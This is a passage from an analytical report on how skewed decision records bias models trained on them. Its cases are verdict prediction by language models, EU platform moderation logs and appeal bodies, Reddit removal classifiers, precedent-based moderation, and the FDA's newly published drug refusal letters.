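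Jeong and Lee conclude that the lawyer role is a "counterweight rather than a reasoning enhancer", meaning that it changes how readily the model convicts but doesn't improve its judgment. They base this on the ELAM cases, where removing the lawyer raised the false guilty rate from 23.2% to 38.8%, cut the false not-guilty rate from 21.6% to 2.0%, and slightly raised overall accuracy. When they replaced the lawyer with a neutral critic, the false guilty rate was 56.4%, so the benefit came from the instruction to argue one side, not from having the model check its work. A milder version of the lawyer produced fewer acquittals, as one would expect if the strength of the defense controls how often the model acquits.

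The results on the CAIL2018 cases fit this reading less well. Removing the lawyer from the full system raised both error rates, the false guilty rate from 10.7% to 27.9% and the false not-guilty rate from 33.9% to 37.1%. A change of threshold alone would not normally raise both, so the defence arguments may sometimes help the model distinguish guilty from not-guilty cases.

Some of the wrongful acquittals came from inconsistent answers rather than legal reasoning. Of the 404 guilty Korean defendants whom Qwen2.5 cleared, it cleared 370 at the offence step. In about 68% of those 370 cases, it wrote that the conduct met the definition of the crime but still answered "no". Jeong and Lee report that such contradictions were much rarer in the commercial models. If so, a stronger model might wrongly acquit fewer guilty defendants under this method, but the two commercial models they tested also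 improved less with it.

### Editing the weights with matched pairs

Wang and colleagues built PROSE to correct wrongful findings of guilt without changing the correct ones. They started with a new dataset, CAIL-MC, of 11,478 matched pairs covering 261 Chinese criminal charges. Each pair contains a conviction from CAIL2018 and a version in which a language model changed one decisive fact and kept the rest of the story as close to the original as possible. The model might add that a psychiatric examination found the defendant unable to control their actions at the time, or that officials had wrongly told the defendant their conduct was legal.

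The rewriting model had to avoid phrases such as "not guilty", and its new fact had to cover every criminal act in the case, so an excuse for one of five thefts would not be enough. Two criminal law students independently read each of 12,564 candidate pairs, and a law professor settled the 1,492 disagreements. The reviewers rejected 1,086 pairs. These checks are much more thorough than those for LJPIV, where annotators inspected random batches. However, the pairs are invented, and in 46.5% of them the new fact concerns culpability, because the researchers chose that kind of change whenever it was workable. In Natural Innocent, culpability accounts for about 11% of acquittals.

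The edit uses the *activations* of a model, the numbers that it computes internally as it reads a text. It has four main steps:

1. Wang and colleagues find training pairs in which the model already judges both halves correctly, and measure how its activations differ between the two halves. These differences indicate how the model represents the absence of an element of guilt.
2. They then take pairs in which the model convicts in both halves, rightly in the guilty half and wrongly in the innocent one. For each innocent half, they use those differences to work out a change in activations that would flip the verdict.
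3. They weaken any part of that change that would also affect correct guilty verdicts, and search for roughly the smallest dose that still works.
4. They calculate one small, permanent change to the model's weights that comes as close as possible to producing all these changes at once.

The last step is a least-squares problem. Write ΔW for the change to the weights, K<sub>F</sub> for the inputs that reach those weights in the cases that need repair, and T<sub>F</sub> for the changes in activations that would repair them. The protected cases, which the model already gets right, fall into three groups, and K<sub>a</sub> stands for the inputs from group a. PROSE picks the ΔW that makes this sum as small as possible:

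$$\frac{\|\Delta W K_F - T_F\|^2}{n_F} + \sum_a \frac{\omega_a}{n_a}\,\|\Delta W K_a\|^2 + \mu\,\|\Delta W\|^2$$

The first term is small when the edit produces the desired repairs, and the second is small when the edit has little effect on the protected cases. The third term keeps the edit small. Each n is the number of inputs in a group, and the weights ω<sub>a</sub> and μ set how much the second and third terms count. The researchers edit a single layer of the model, once for each legal step. The edited model answers as quickly as before, whereas OBJECTION takes about seven calls to the model for each case.

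When Wang and colleagues dropped the protective second term for GLM-4, the other model they edited, the edit corrected 99.8% of the wrongful guilty verdicts but also overturned the correct verdict in 97% of the matching guilty cases.

With the protection in place, PROSE had a false guilty rate of 8.4% and a false not-guilty rate of 8.6% on new matched pairs with Qwen3. The rates for GLM-4 were 15.0% and 10.6%. Among the pairs for which the unedited model had returned a guilty verdict for both halves, the edited Qwen3 got both halves right 76% of the time and the edited GLM-4 62% of the time. With OBJECTION, the figures on the same pairs were 54% for Qwen3 and 37% for GLM-4.

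Wang and colleagues also checked whether PROSE had merely moved the threshold for a guilty verdict. They subtracted a fixed amount from all of the unedited models' guilt scores, choosing the amount that corrected as many wrongful guilty verdicts as PROSE did. With Qwen3, this overturned 17.5% of the correct guilty verdicts, while PROSE overturned 8.5%. With GLM-4, the figures were 24.3% and 7.1%. PROSE therefore made the models better at separating guilty from not guilty on these pairs.

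Much of the edit is still a general shift towards leniency. In the pairs that needed repair, Qwen3's median guilt score fell by 0.51 for the innocent halves and by 0.47 for the guilty halves. Most of the guilty verdicts did not change because the size of the shift varied from pair to pair.

The benefit also shrank on cases from Criminal-S, another Chinese collection. Wang and colleagues took 200 of its cases and wrote four versions of each: two with enough evidence to support the charge, one missing something essential, and one with only an accusation.

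| Criminal-S cases | Qwen3: false guilty rate | Qwen3: false not-guilty rate | GLM-4: false guilty rate | GLM-4: false not-guilty rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 63% | 3% | 84% | 0.3% |
| Fine-tuned on the pairs | 97% | 2% | 97% | 2% |
| OBJECTION | 21% | 33% | 17% | 44% |
| PROSE | 50% | 14% | 49% | 8% |

The edited models still found the charge established in about half the cases that lacked enough evidence. OBJECTION was more accurate overall than PROSE with Qwen3 (73% vs. 68%) but less accurate with GLM-4 (69% vs. 72%). Someone who cares mainly about avoiding wrongful convictions would probably choose OBJECTION, despite its much higher false not-guilty rates.

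### Facts written by one side

Jeong and Lee identify a reason besides the shortage of acquittals for models to over-predict guilt: criminal judgments present the facts from the prosecution's side. A case reaches court only after investigators have decided that the suspect probably did it, and the written judgment of a conviction largely repeats their version of events. CAIL2018 takes its case descriptions from such judgments, and LJPIV and CAIL-MC both build on those descriptions.

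Suppose prosecutors accuse a man of borrowing money that he never intended to repay. His intention may be the only thing in dispute at the trial, but if the court convicts him, the judgment will state as a fact that he never intended to repay. A model trained on thousands of these judgments learns from descriptions that leave out the dispute and contain every element of the crime, followed by a conviction.

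Adding acquittals to the training data would not remove this slant. If the new texts describe the prosecution's charges, they still present the man's lack of intention as fact, and the model has to learn that the same words sometimes lead to an acquittal. If they give the judge's reasons for acquitting, they are slanted the other way, and the model may learn to recognize who is telling the story instead of judging the evidence, as it could with the two sources of Canadian refugee decisions.

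In the Korean data, courts acquitted 1,464 of the 2,121 defendants at the offence step, mostly because the evidence was insufficient. If the description doesn't reveal that a witness was unreliable, even a model with strong legal skills has no basis to acquit. Some of the 84% false guilty rate for the untrained Qwen2.5 may therefore reflect missing information rather than a learned bias. Jeong and Lee's lawyer role is a sensible response because it instructs the model to doubt what it reads, but the model still can't tell from general doubt which accusations rest on weak evidence.

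Nobody has yet measured how much of the bias comes from one-sided narration. Doing so would require giving a model two descriptions of the same cases, one by the prosecution and one by the defence or a neutral observer, and comparing its verdicts.

Decisions in which prosecutors drop a case could provide better material. In *The Cases LJP Never Sees*, Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected 4,630 decisions that Chinese prosecutors had published, including some not to prosecute. Prosecutors dropped these real cases because there was too little evidence, no crime, or a crime too minor to punish. The published decisions also have some slant. Legal experts had to delete sentences that gave away the outcome, such as a remark that the evidence was sufficient, and add details where the facts given were not enough to support the decision.

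Among seven recent models, the best F1 score was 0.93 for cases that prosecutors took to court and 0.83 for those they dropped for lack of evidence, but only 0.61 where there was no crime and 0.58 where the crime was too minor. Lu and colleagues then tried rewarding a model for correct answers while giving it more training examples of one outcome at a time. The model either gave that answer more often in general, without getting better at telling cases apart, or failed to learn the harder distinctions.

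### The base rate that none of them restores

None of these methods teaches a model how often courts acquit. The correct verdict is "not guilty" in half of the cases in LJPIV and CAIL-MC, and in 62% of those in Natural Innocent. These proportions are useful for measuring both false "guilty" and false "not guilty" predictions, but the share of real Chinese trials that end in acquittal is closer to 5 in 10,000. A model that predicted acquittals at the rate in its training data would overestimate them by a factor of about a thousand.

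The base rate also determines whether a higher threshold is worth the guilty people it frees. Jeong and Lee defend their trade-off with the maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Their method easily meets that standard on the 560 LJPIV cases, where it spares 119 innocent people and frees only 84 guilty ones.

If the same error rates applied to 10,000 defendants, of whom 5 should be acquitted, the method would spare about 2 innocent people and free about 3,000 more guilty ones. By the ten-to-one standard, it would be worth using only if at least 6.6% of defendants should be acquitted. PROSE would do better, but it would still acquit about 860 guilty people along with 4 or 5 innocent ones, at its rates for Qwen3 on the matched pairs.

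This calculation treats the courts' acquittal rate as the share of defendants who deserve to be acquitted. The true share may be higher, because Chinese prosecutors are under pressure to avoid acquittals. It is probably higher still among people the police have just arrested, so a method that would be reckless as a substitute for a trial could be reasonable for flagging cases for prosecutors to re-examine.

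To set a threshold for that purpose, a developer would need to know how often prosecutors drop cases and why. Lu and colleagues kept the outcomes in their dataset in the proportions they found, reasoning that test data should match the cases a system will be used on. But their 4,630 decisions cover twelve years, and prosecutors charged 1.4 million people in 2025 alone. Unless prosecutors publish every kind of decision at the same rate, those proportions reflect the published record rather than the prosecutors' caseload.

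## Platform moderation: removals without the posts left up, and a few chosen appeals

Chinese prosecutors publish some of their decisions to drop a case, but online platforms publish nothing comparable when they decide to leave a post up. EU law requires platforms to report every restriction they impose, and the resulting public log has billions of entries, far more than any of the court records described so far. But the log contains only restrictions, without the posts they applied to. Appeals, the other main public source, include decisions to leave posts up, but they cover a tiny and unrepresentative share of cases.

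### What a statement of reasons contains

The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires a platform that restricts a user's content or account to send the user a *statement of reasons*. Restrictions include removing a post, showing it to fewer people, suspending an account and cutting off payments. The platform must also file the statement, without personal data, in the DSA Transparency Database, which the European Commission opened to the public in September 2023. The duty first applied to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and since February 2024 it has applied to online platforms generally.

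In *Automated Transparency*, Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) compared the database with the law and counted 33 fields about each decision, only eight of which were always mandatory. An entry gives the type of restriction, a broad category of violation, the kind of content (such as text or video), and whether software detected the problem or made the decision. It also records whether the platform relied on the law or on its own terms of service. Platforms cited their own terms in 99.8% of a sample of 131 million statements from November 2023.

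Platforms have up to 5,000 characters to describe the facts of each case. Facebook and Instagram used the same two sentences throughout the sample, one for content and one for accounts. The one for content reads "This content was determined to violate terms of use". TikTok used the same sentence in 98.5% of its statements, stating only that it had acted on its own initiative.

A court judgment at least describes what happened, but Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Transparency Falls Short* that outsiders can't link a platform's statement of reasons to the post it concerns. This protects users' privacy, but it means a model trained on the database could learn which restrictions go with which labels without seeing the posts.

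### What the log cannot show

If platforms obey the law, every restriction is published, but a decision to leave a post up produces no entry, even if someone reported the post and a moderator examined it. This is sensible because the law provides an explanation for the person who has lost something, much as the Canadian tribunal wrote reasons mainly for the claimants it refused.

Without a count of the posts left up, nobody can calculate what share of its users' posts a platform removes. *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2025) reports each platform's statements per logged-in user instead, because the researchers had no figures for total content. Over 100 days, TikTok filed 1.36 statements per user, YouTube 0.04 and LinkedIn 0.001. TikTok may be stricter, but its users may also post more or break the rules more often.

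Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Suppose a platform files 1,000 statements about hate speech in May and 2,000 in June. The log would show the same increase whether users had posted twice as much hate speech or the platform had tightened its rule, improved its detection software or started using the "hate speech" label for posts that it used to file under something else.

The platforms' log also doesn't show the boundary between allowed and forbidden posts. The hypothetical tribunal's record still had 60 grants to compare with its refusals, but the log has no posts that were left up. Even if it included the removed posts, and 30% of them contained a certain word, that could mean either that the word leads to removal or that 30% of all posts contain it.

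Tessa and colleagues describe earlier projects that used language models to match statements of reasons to clauses in a platform's terms of service. This can help a user find the stated norm behind a decision, but it can't show how the platform applies that norm, because the model isn't given the posts that the platform judged acceptable.

### Two audits of the database

Trujillo and colleagues examined all 353 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days, from September 2023 to January 2024. They compared these with the summary reports that the same law requires platforms to publish. The two sources cover periods that only partly overlap, but some differences between them are too large for that to explain.

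| | Platform's own report | Database |
|---|---|---|
| X: number of actions | 2.05 million in 54 days | 466,400 in 100 days |
| X: actions against accounts that used automation | 74% | None |
| TikTok: removals by software | 45% (excluding ads) | 95% |
| Facebook: removals by software | 94% | No fully automated decisions |
| Instagram: removals by software | 98% | No fully automated decisions |

X's own report listed about 38,000 actions a day, but X filed only about 4,700 statements a day. It labelled 99.8% of those statements as concerning synthetic media, such as AI-generated images, although the report was mostly about spam accounts. X claimed that it always acted on the day the content appeared and never used software to help, which is hard to believe. A model trained on these statements would learn to associate X's moderation almost entirely with synthetic media.

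Other mismatches may have innocent explanations. Meta labelled nearly all decisions on Facebook and Instagram, which it owns, "partially automated", perhaps because its staff check the software's accuracy. Snapchat recorded hundreds of reports from "trusted flaggers" before the EU had appointed any, apparently because it has its own programme with the same name. Pinterest's figures were largely consistent. Platforms write both the reports and the statements, so a mismatch shows that at least one is wrong or that the two use different definitions, but it doesn't show which, if either, is accurate.

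The second audit, by Tessa and colleagues, covered 1.58 billion statements that the same eight platforms filed between March and October 2024, around the June elections to the European Parliament. It found no meaningful change in how many restrictions the platforms reported or how quickly they acted, although platforms had said in their risk assessments that they were taking special measures for the elections.

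The one clear exception came on September 11, when LinkedIn restricted a batch of comments for election misinformation, about 45 days after users had posted them. Tessa and colleagues could identify this batch only because LinkedIn had chosen a specific category instead of a vague one. They allow that the other platforms may also have acted, since preventive measures produce no statements and broad labels can hide a change in what a platform removes. The European Commission has opened proceedings against Facebook, Instagram and X over risks to elections and public debate, but the database did not show the alleged shortcomings.

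Tessa and colleagues also checked whether the data had improved since the first 100 days. The vaguest category, "scope of platform service", covers everything from age limits to nudity and banned goods. Its average share across the platforms fell only slightly, from 42.68% to 41.04%. YouTube and Snapchat used it much less, but Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X used it more. Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and TikTok never filled in any of the optional fields the audit examined. X still reported that it acted with no delay and that 99% of its moderation was purely manual.

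The audit also found errors. On one day in May 2024, TikTok filed more than 12,000 statements that dated the restriction before the content was posted. These were only about 0.1% of its statements that day, but a developer who filtered the data in certain ways could end up with a much higher share.

The law also lets approved researchers ask platforms for internal data. In *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*, Tessa, Amram and colleagues (2025) propose using this right to obtain moderated posts, work out what the statements about them should have contained, and compare the results with the database. This could expose false or missing statements. But because the procedure starts from moderated posts, it would supply their missing content but not the posts left up.

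### The Oversight Board's 65 decisions

The Oversight Board is an independent body, funded by Meta, that hears appeals about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Its decisions are much more informative than statements of reasons because they describe the post and explain how the rule applies. They also cover posts that Meta left up. According to its *2024 Annual Report*, the Board received 558,235 appeals that year but issued only 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals.

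Like the US Supreme Court, the Board chooses nearly all of its cases, and it doesn't choose them to be typical. In 2024, its interest in elections led it to take cases about voter fraud, misinformation and political satire. The appeals it chooses from are also unevenly spread across regions. The United States and Canada accounted for 33% of them, Central and South Asia for 7% and sub-Saharan Africa for 3%.

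The annual report doesn't give an overturn rate. But 31 of the 65 decisions were "summary decisions", which the Board issues when Meta has already reversed itself after the Board drew its attention to the case. Meta had therefore admitted a mistake in at least 48% of the decisions. The overturn rate could be anywhere from 48% to 100%, and it would depend heavily on how many of these admitted mistakes the Board chose to write up.

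*H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), a summary published by Meta, counts 326 recommendations that the company had answered by the end of 2025. It does not give the number of appeals, decisions or reversals, but it does announce that the Board will, for the first time, review Meta's approach to disabling accounts. Account restrictions made up 57% of Facebook's statements and 56% of Instagram's in the first 100 days of the EU database. A model that learned about Meta's moderation from the Board's decisions would have been trained on much more text about individual posts than about account restrictions, the most common kind of restriction in those statements.

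### Appeals Centre Europe: 77% and 59%

The Digital Services Act also lets users take disputes to independent bodies outside the courts. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, checks whether a platform followed its own rules. It charges users nothing and bills the platform for each decision, but its decisions aren't binding. When the centre accepts a dispute, it asks the platform for the content. If the platform doesn't send it within 30 days, the centre can issue a "default decision" in the user's favour.

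Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report November 2024 to August 2025* reported that more than three-quarters of the centre's decisions had gone against platforms. Most of those were default decisions. The centre's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* instead emphasizes the cases in which the centre saw the content. The two periods overlap by five months.

| | First report | Second report |
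|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,565 | 10,285 |
| Default decision for the user | 52% | 72% |
| Platform overturned after review | 25% | 17% |
| Platform upheld after review | 23% | 12% |
| Against the platform, all decisions | 77% | 88% |
| Against the platform, reviewed cases only | 52% | 59% |

Defaults make the biggest difference for suspended accounts. In the first report, more than 90% of decisions about suspensions went against the platform. In the second, 35% of the suspension decisions in which the centre saw the content went against the platform, although there were fewer than 150 of these decisions. A model that treated every default as proof of a mistake would learn that platforms almost never suspend an account correctly.

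The 59% figure also depends on which cases the centre could review. It overturned 63% of decisions to leave a post up, 52% of removals and 35% of account suspensions. Posts left up made up about three-quarters of the reviewed cases, partly because the centre could use the link in the complaint when the platform sent nothing. But 44% of the disputes it accepted were about suspended accounts, which it could rarely review. If the reviewed cases had matched the mix of accepted disputes, the overall figure would have been about 49%. (This assumes that the cases it couldn't review would have turned out like those it could.)

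Campaign groups also raised the overall rate, which would be about 54% without their cases. Three organizations that monitor hate speech brought more than 1,000 of the 2,907 reviewed cases, all concerning posts that platforms had left up, and the centre agreed with them 68% of the time. The groups were looking for violations, so their success rate is weak evidence about ordinary posts, but it is useful evidence of a particular weakness. One of them, the Slovak association digiQ, won 84% of its reviewed cases, mostly over hate speech in Slovak that platforms' automated filters had missed or that the platforms had not assessed.

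### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

A platform's error rate is the share of all its decisions that are wrong. Its overturn rate covers only the decisions that someone disputed and a reviewer examined, and people are more likely to dispute decisions they think are wrong.

Suppose a platform makes a million decisions and gets 2% of them wrong. Users dispute one in 100 of the 20,000 wrong decisions and one in 7,000 of the 980,000 correct ones. A reviewer therefore receives 200 wrong decisions and 140 correct ones, judges them all perfectly, and overturns 59% of them. A platform that got 30% of its decisions wrong would have the same overturn rate if its users were a little over three times as likely to dispute a wrong decision as a correct one.

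The number of reviewed cases is also tiny compared with the number of decisions. Appeals Centre Europe reviewed 341 removals by Facebook in a year, while Facebook filed 260 million statements of reasons in the eight months that Tessa and colleagues studied. There is no such total for posts left up.

Reviewers can also be wrong, or can reasonably read a rule differently. Platforms rejected or ignored nearly all of the centre's decisions in the cases from the three campaign groups. The 59% measures only how often the centre disagreed with platforms in a selected group of cases.

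### Reddit classifiers trained on half-removed samples

On Reddit, volunteer moderators run separate communities, each with its own rules. Researchers have obtained both the removed comments and those left up. Over ten months in 2016 and 2017, one team copied comments as users posted them and checked 24 hours later which ones had disappeared. The team collected about 2.8 million removed comments from 100 communities. In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) combined these with other comments from October and November 2016, so that removed comments made up half of each community's data.

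They wanted to discover the communities' unwritten rules. For each community, they trained a classifier that randomly splits a comment in two, scores each part and adds the scores to predict whether moderators removed the comment. Because it is trained on fragments, it can also score a single phrase. In a fantasy football community, "should I use" scored highly, probably because moderators remove questions about a user's own team. "San Francisco" also scored highly in a video game community, which suggests that its moderators are strict about off-topic remarks.

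These records contain information that the written rules lack. When Kim and colleagues gave ChatGPT a community's name and asked it to predict removals, its average F1 was 0.70. Adding the official rules to the prompt gave 0.68, while BERT, a much smaller model trained on each community's past removals, reached 0.81. For fantasy football, ChatGPT scored 0.48 with the rules and BERT scored 0.82. One reason the rules helped so little overall is that most violations are things like insults and spam, which ChatGPT already recognizes.

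Scores like these come from balanced test data, in which half of the comments had been removed by moderators. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that moderators remove only about 5% of comments. A hypothetical classifier that flags 80% of the comments moderators would remove and 20% of those they would leave up would have an F1 of 0.80 on balanced data, close to the scores above.

| Out of 10,000 comments | Half removed | 5% removed |
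|---|---|---|
| Removed by moderators | 5,000 | 500 |
| Correctly flagged | 4,000 | 400 |
| Left up by moderators | 5,000 | 9,500 |
| Wrongly flagged | 1,000 | 1,900 |
| Precision | 80% | 17% |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.29 |

The classifier tells the two kinds of comment apart equally well in both columns. But at the real removal rate, about five of every six comments it flags are ones moderators would have left alone. It also flags 23% of all comments, more than four times as many as moderators remove.

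The balanced sample also affects conclusions about the rules. Kim and colleagues suspected that many communities remove any mention of their moderators, or "mods". They had chatbots write 50 comments that used the word "mod" without criticizing anyone, and 16 of their 60 classifiers flagged all 50. They then checked the real comments in their dataset and found that moderators in 16% of communities had removed more than 90% of the comments containing the word.

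That 90% comes from a sample with one removed comment for each one left up, whereas Reddit has one for every 19. Adjusting for this changes the odds of removal from 9 to 1 to 9 to 19, a removal rate of about 32%. By this estimate, even in a community at the 90% mark, about two-thirds of comments that mention "mod" stay up. The word is still a strong warning sign, since 32% is more than six times the average removal rate, but these communities don't ban the subject.

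Kim and colleagues chose the half-and-half split themselves, so anyone who knows the real removal rate can correct for it, much as King and Zeng correct for a known sampling fraction. At a removal rate of 5%, a well-calibrated classifier's score must be above 0.95, not 0.5, to indicate that moderators would probably remove a comment. Communities remove different shares of comments, so each would need its own threshold. Users of the EU database can't make this correction because they don't know how many posts the platforms left up.

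The timing of the samples is harder to correct. The removed comments span ten months, but the added ones come from only two. A classifier might therefore learn to treat topics from the other eight months as signs of a violation.

### Moderation by stored precedent

Some moderation systems look up past cases each time they assess a post, instead of relying only on what a model learned in training. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, describe such a system, CaseLaw, which they built at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu. It works as follows:

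1. A language model turns the post into a structured summary that includes its main claim, its topic and quotations of the riskiest phrases.
2. Another model converts the summary into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings have similar numbers.
3. The system finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000 that human moderators have labelled.
4. Each of these votes for its own label, provided that it is similar enough to the new post. The label with the most votes wins. If no case is similar enough, the post goes to a human.

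When a rule changes, moderators using CaseLaw relabel the affected cases and don't have to retrain a model. Lu and colleagues tested this on posts about hostility between men and women, which they sorted into four levels of risk. After a rule change that altered a fifth of the labels, CaseLaw's average recall fell from 83.9% to 82.8%, while a conventionally trained model's fell from 76.6% to 65.6%.

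The stored cases decide the outcome, so their selection matters. Lu and colleagues varied the balance of the four labels in the library while keeping its size and the test posts the same.

| Most common label : least common | Average F1 | Recall for the worst-served label |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.838 | 76.6% |
| 2:1 | 0.818 | 71.9% |
| 4:1 | 0.765 | 63.7% |
| 8:1 | 0.693 | 51.4% |

Suppose the library holds eight times as many cases with one label as with another, and a borderline post resembles both kinds equally closely. About 14 of the 16 nearest cases will have the more common label, so the post will get that label. Near-duplicates cause a similar problem, and the average F1 fell to 0.695 when they made up three-quarters of the library.

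This experiment is good evidence that a skewed collection of cases can cause skewed decisions, because only the library changed. But Lu and colleagues created the imbalance on purpose, so the experiment does not show how skewed the libraries of working systems are.

They recommend storing equal numbers of cases for each label. This protects the rare labels, but it brings back the problem with the Reddit samples, because the votes then treat every label as equally common. In one test on 5,000 posts, 96% of the posts that CaseLaw marked as risky were risky. The error rates in that test imply that about three-quarters of all the posts were risky. If only 5% had been, the same error rates would mean that only about 31% of the marked posts were risky.

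A library built from a log of restrictions would be worse. Even if the log included the posts, every stored case would be an example of a restriction, so the system could restrict a new post or send it to a human, but never clear it. The Oversight Board's decisions would supply examples of both posts that were restricted and posts that were allowed, but there are only 65 decisions a year, so most new posts would have no close match.

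CaseLaw also logs the posts it has handled so that they can be added to its library. Moderators periodically check a sample from each batch, and if they agree with at least 95% of the labels in the sample, the whole batch can enter the library. This limits the overall error rate but could let through a consistent mistake about an uncommon kind of post. If 3% of a batch were posts in which people quoted abuse they had received, and the system had wrongly marked all of them as violations, the batch could still pass with 97% agreement. Those posts would then become precedents for restricting the next person who quoted such abuse.

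## US drug regulation: refusal letters that were secret until 2025

The EU's moderation log contains restrictions but not the posts that platforms left up. By contrast, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines, long published its reasons for approving drugs but kept its reasons for refusing them confidential. In July 2025 it began releasing refusal letters in bulk, but every letter in the first batch concerned a product it had since approved.

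### Why approvals were public and refusals were not

A company that wants to sell a drug sends the FDA an application with its trial results and details of how it makes the product. If the agency can't approve the application as it stands after a round of review, it sends the company a *complete response letter*. The letter lists the application's faults, which may concern safety, efficacy (whether the drug works) or manufacturing, and may recommend ways to fix them. The company can then resubmit, and refused applications are often approved later.

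When the FDA approves a drug, it posts its reviews online, usually along with any earlier refusal letters. Arnold & Porter's *Transparency So Radical It Overlooks Law and Tradition* (2025) explains that the agency traditionally treated every part of an application as confidential until approval. According to the lawyer Jungman (2025), an FDA regulation forbids the agency to disclose even that an unapproved application exists. Outsiders were therefore more likely to see a refusal letter if the drug was later approved.

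In 2010 the FDA's transparency task force proposed publishing the letters, but drug companies objected that they contained commercial secrets protected by law, and the agency didn't act on the proposal. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* recounts that Scott Gottlieb, a later commissioner, also favoured publication and then decided against it. Gottlieb said afterwards that the obstacle was the staff time needed to black out confidential details, not the industry's objections. Herder (2018), in *Reviving the FDA's Authority to Publicly Explain*, found it "puzzling" that the agency's other transparency measures left out refusals, given the public health case for including them.

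### What companies disclosed about their own refusals

For drugs that never won approval, the public had to rely largely on the companies' own announcements. Peter Lurie and five FDA colleagues, who could read the confidential letters, checked those announcements in a 2015 study in the medical journal BMJ. They took 61 letters from August 2008 to June 2013, split each into separate reasons for refusal, and looked for the same reasons in the company's press release. Companies issued no press release at all for 11 of the letters (18%). Gaffney (2015), in *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency When Drugs are Rejected*, reports how much the public learned:

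| What the FDA told the company | Number | Also in a press release |
|---|---|---|
| All reasons for refusal | 687 | 93 (14%) |
| Reasons concerning efficacy | 191 | 30 (16%) |
| Reasons concerning safety | 150 | 22 (15%) |
| Letters calling for a new safety or efficacy trial | 32 | 19 (59%) |
| Letters reporting more deaths among treated patients | 7 | 1 (14%) |

The average letter gave about eleven reasons for refusal, and companies disclosed one or two of them. They were far more likely to disclose that they had to run another trial, perhaps because investors would notice the cost and delay anyway. Someone who read only the press releases would often learn what the FDA wanted next but not why it had refused approval.

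Companies disclosed even less about refusals at an earlier stage. The FDA can decline to review an application that is too deficient, and it then sends a "refuse-to-file" letter. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues found in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (2021) that companies had disclosed only 16 of 103 such letters, and 35 of the 644 reasons in them (5%). Most of the 644 reasons (84.5%) were scientific deficiencies rather than clerical problems. The letters released from 2025 onward were complete response letters, so they didn't fill this gap.

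### A record in which every refusal is cured

On July 10, 2025, the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters on openFDA, its public data site. The letters concerned applications for drugs and biological products (such as vaccines) submitted between 2020 and 2024. The agency's announcement described them as "associated with since-approved applications", and *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort* (Eglovitch, 2025) also reports that all the products had later won approval. According to *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy* (Wicks and Butler, 2025), the vast majority of the letters were already available in the approval files. The release made them much easier to find and download but added little to the published record.

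A model that learned about refusals only from these letters would have no example of one that lasted, but an older study found many. Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya (2014), in *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval*, used the agency's letters and internal reviews to follow 302 drugs with new active ingredients, first submitted between October 2000 and September 2012. The FDA approved 151 of them at the first attempt and refused the other 151. By June 2013 it had approved 71 of the refused drugs (47%), and the other 80 were still unapproved.

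The two groups of refused drugs had different faults:

| Fault found at the first review | Later approved (71 drugs) | Not approved (80 drugs) | All refusals (151 drugs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 28 (39%) | 61 (76%) | 89 (59%) |
| Safety | 37 (52%) | 43 (54%) | 80 (53%) |
| More deaths than in the comparison group | 0 | 11 (14%) | 11 (7%) |

If only the letters for later-approved drugs had been public, readers would have seen efficacy faults in 39% of refusals instead of 59%. They would have had almost exactly the right share for safety faults, yet every drug with a higher death rate would have been absent. An audit that compared only the broad categories would have passed the record on safety while missing the loss of its most serious cases. (Sacks and colleagues counted a death rate as higher even if the difference could have been due to chance.)

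A record that includes only later-approved drugs also hides which faults are hardest to fix. Among all refused drugs, the FDA later approved 31% of those with an efficacy fault and 69% of those without one. In the limited record, both figures are 100%. Reweighting its letters cannot recover the difference, because it contains no drugs that were never approved.

Before 2025, press releases could have filled some of this gap, but Lurie's team found that companies mentioned higher mortality in only one case out of seven. The refusal letters for the drugs with higher death rates in the study by Sacks and colleagues would not have appeared in approval files either, because none of those drugs went on to gain approval. The samples are small and cover different periods, and the FDA also posts transcripts of advisory committee meetings, where outside experts discuss some applications. Still, a model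 trained on public documents probably had very few examples of the FDA turning down a drug because more patients had died.

The record would also make companies appear to correct faults faster than they usually do. In the same study, the median time from refusal to eventual approval was 435 days, and the longest was 2,374. A drug refused in December 2024 would have been included in the July 2025 release if it was approved within six months, but not if it took the median time, which would have put its approval in early 2026. Recent refusals in the batch therefore overrepresent faults that companies could correct quickly.

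The July letters could reasonably serve as teaching material. A company that receives a refusal can study how others overcame similar objections, and the FDA complained in its announcement that companies kept repeating each other's mistakes. Companies that try again also often succeed. Of the 151 refused drugs, companies resubmitted 87 for the same use by June 2013, and the FDA approved 71 of those (82%). But companies presumably resubmit when they think they can fix the problem. The other 64 drugs, which companies had not resubmitted for that use, also matter to an investor or patient asking what a refusal means.

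These figures are old and leave out generic drugs and biological products, so they are not reliable estimates of the rates for 2025. Some of the 80 drugs may also have been approved after the study ended. A general-purpose model's training data may include news reports about failed drugs, or this study, so the model won't necessarily share the letters' skew.

### Letters for drugs without approval

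The larger change came on September 4, 2025, when the FDA released 89 letters it had sent since the start of 2024 about applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn. Wicks and Butler (2025) note in *Radical Transparency, Act II* that the public had never had access to such letters. The agency promised to release new letters promptly after sending them, and to publish older ones about withdrawn or abandoned applications in batches. It would name the companies but remove trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal details.

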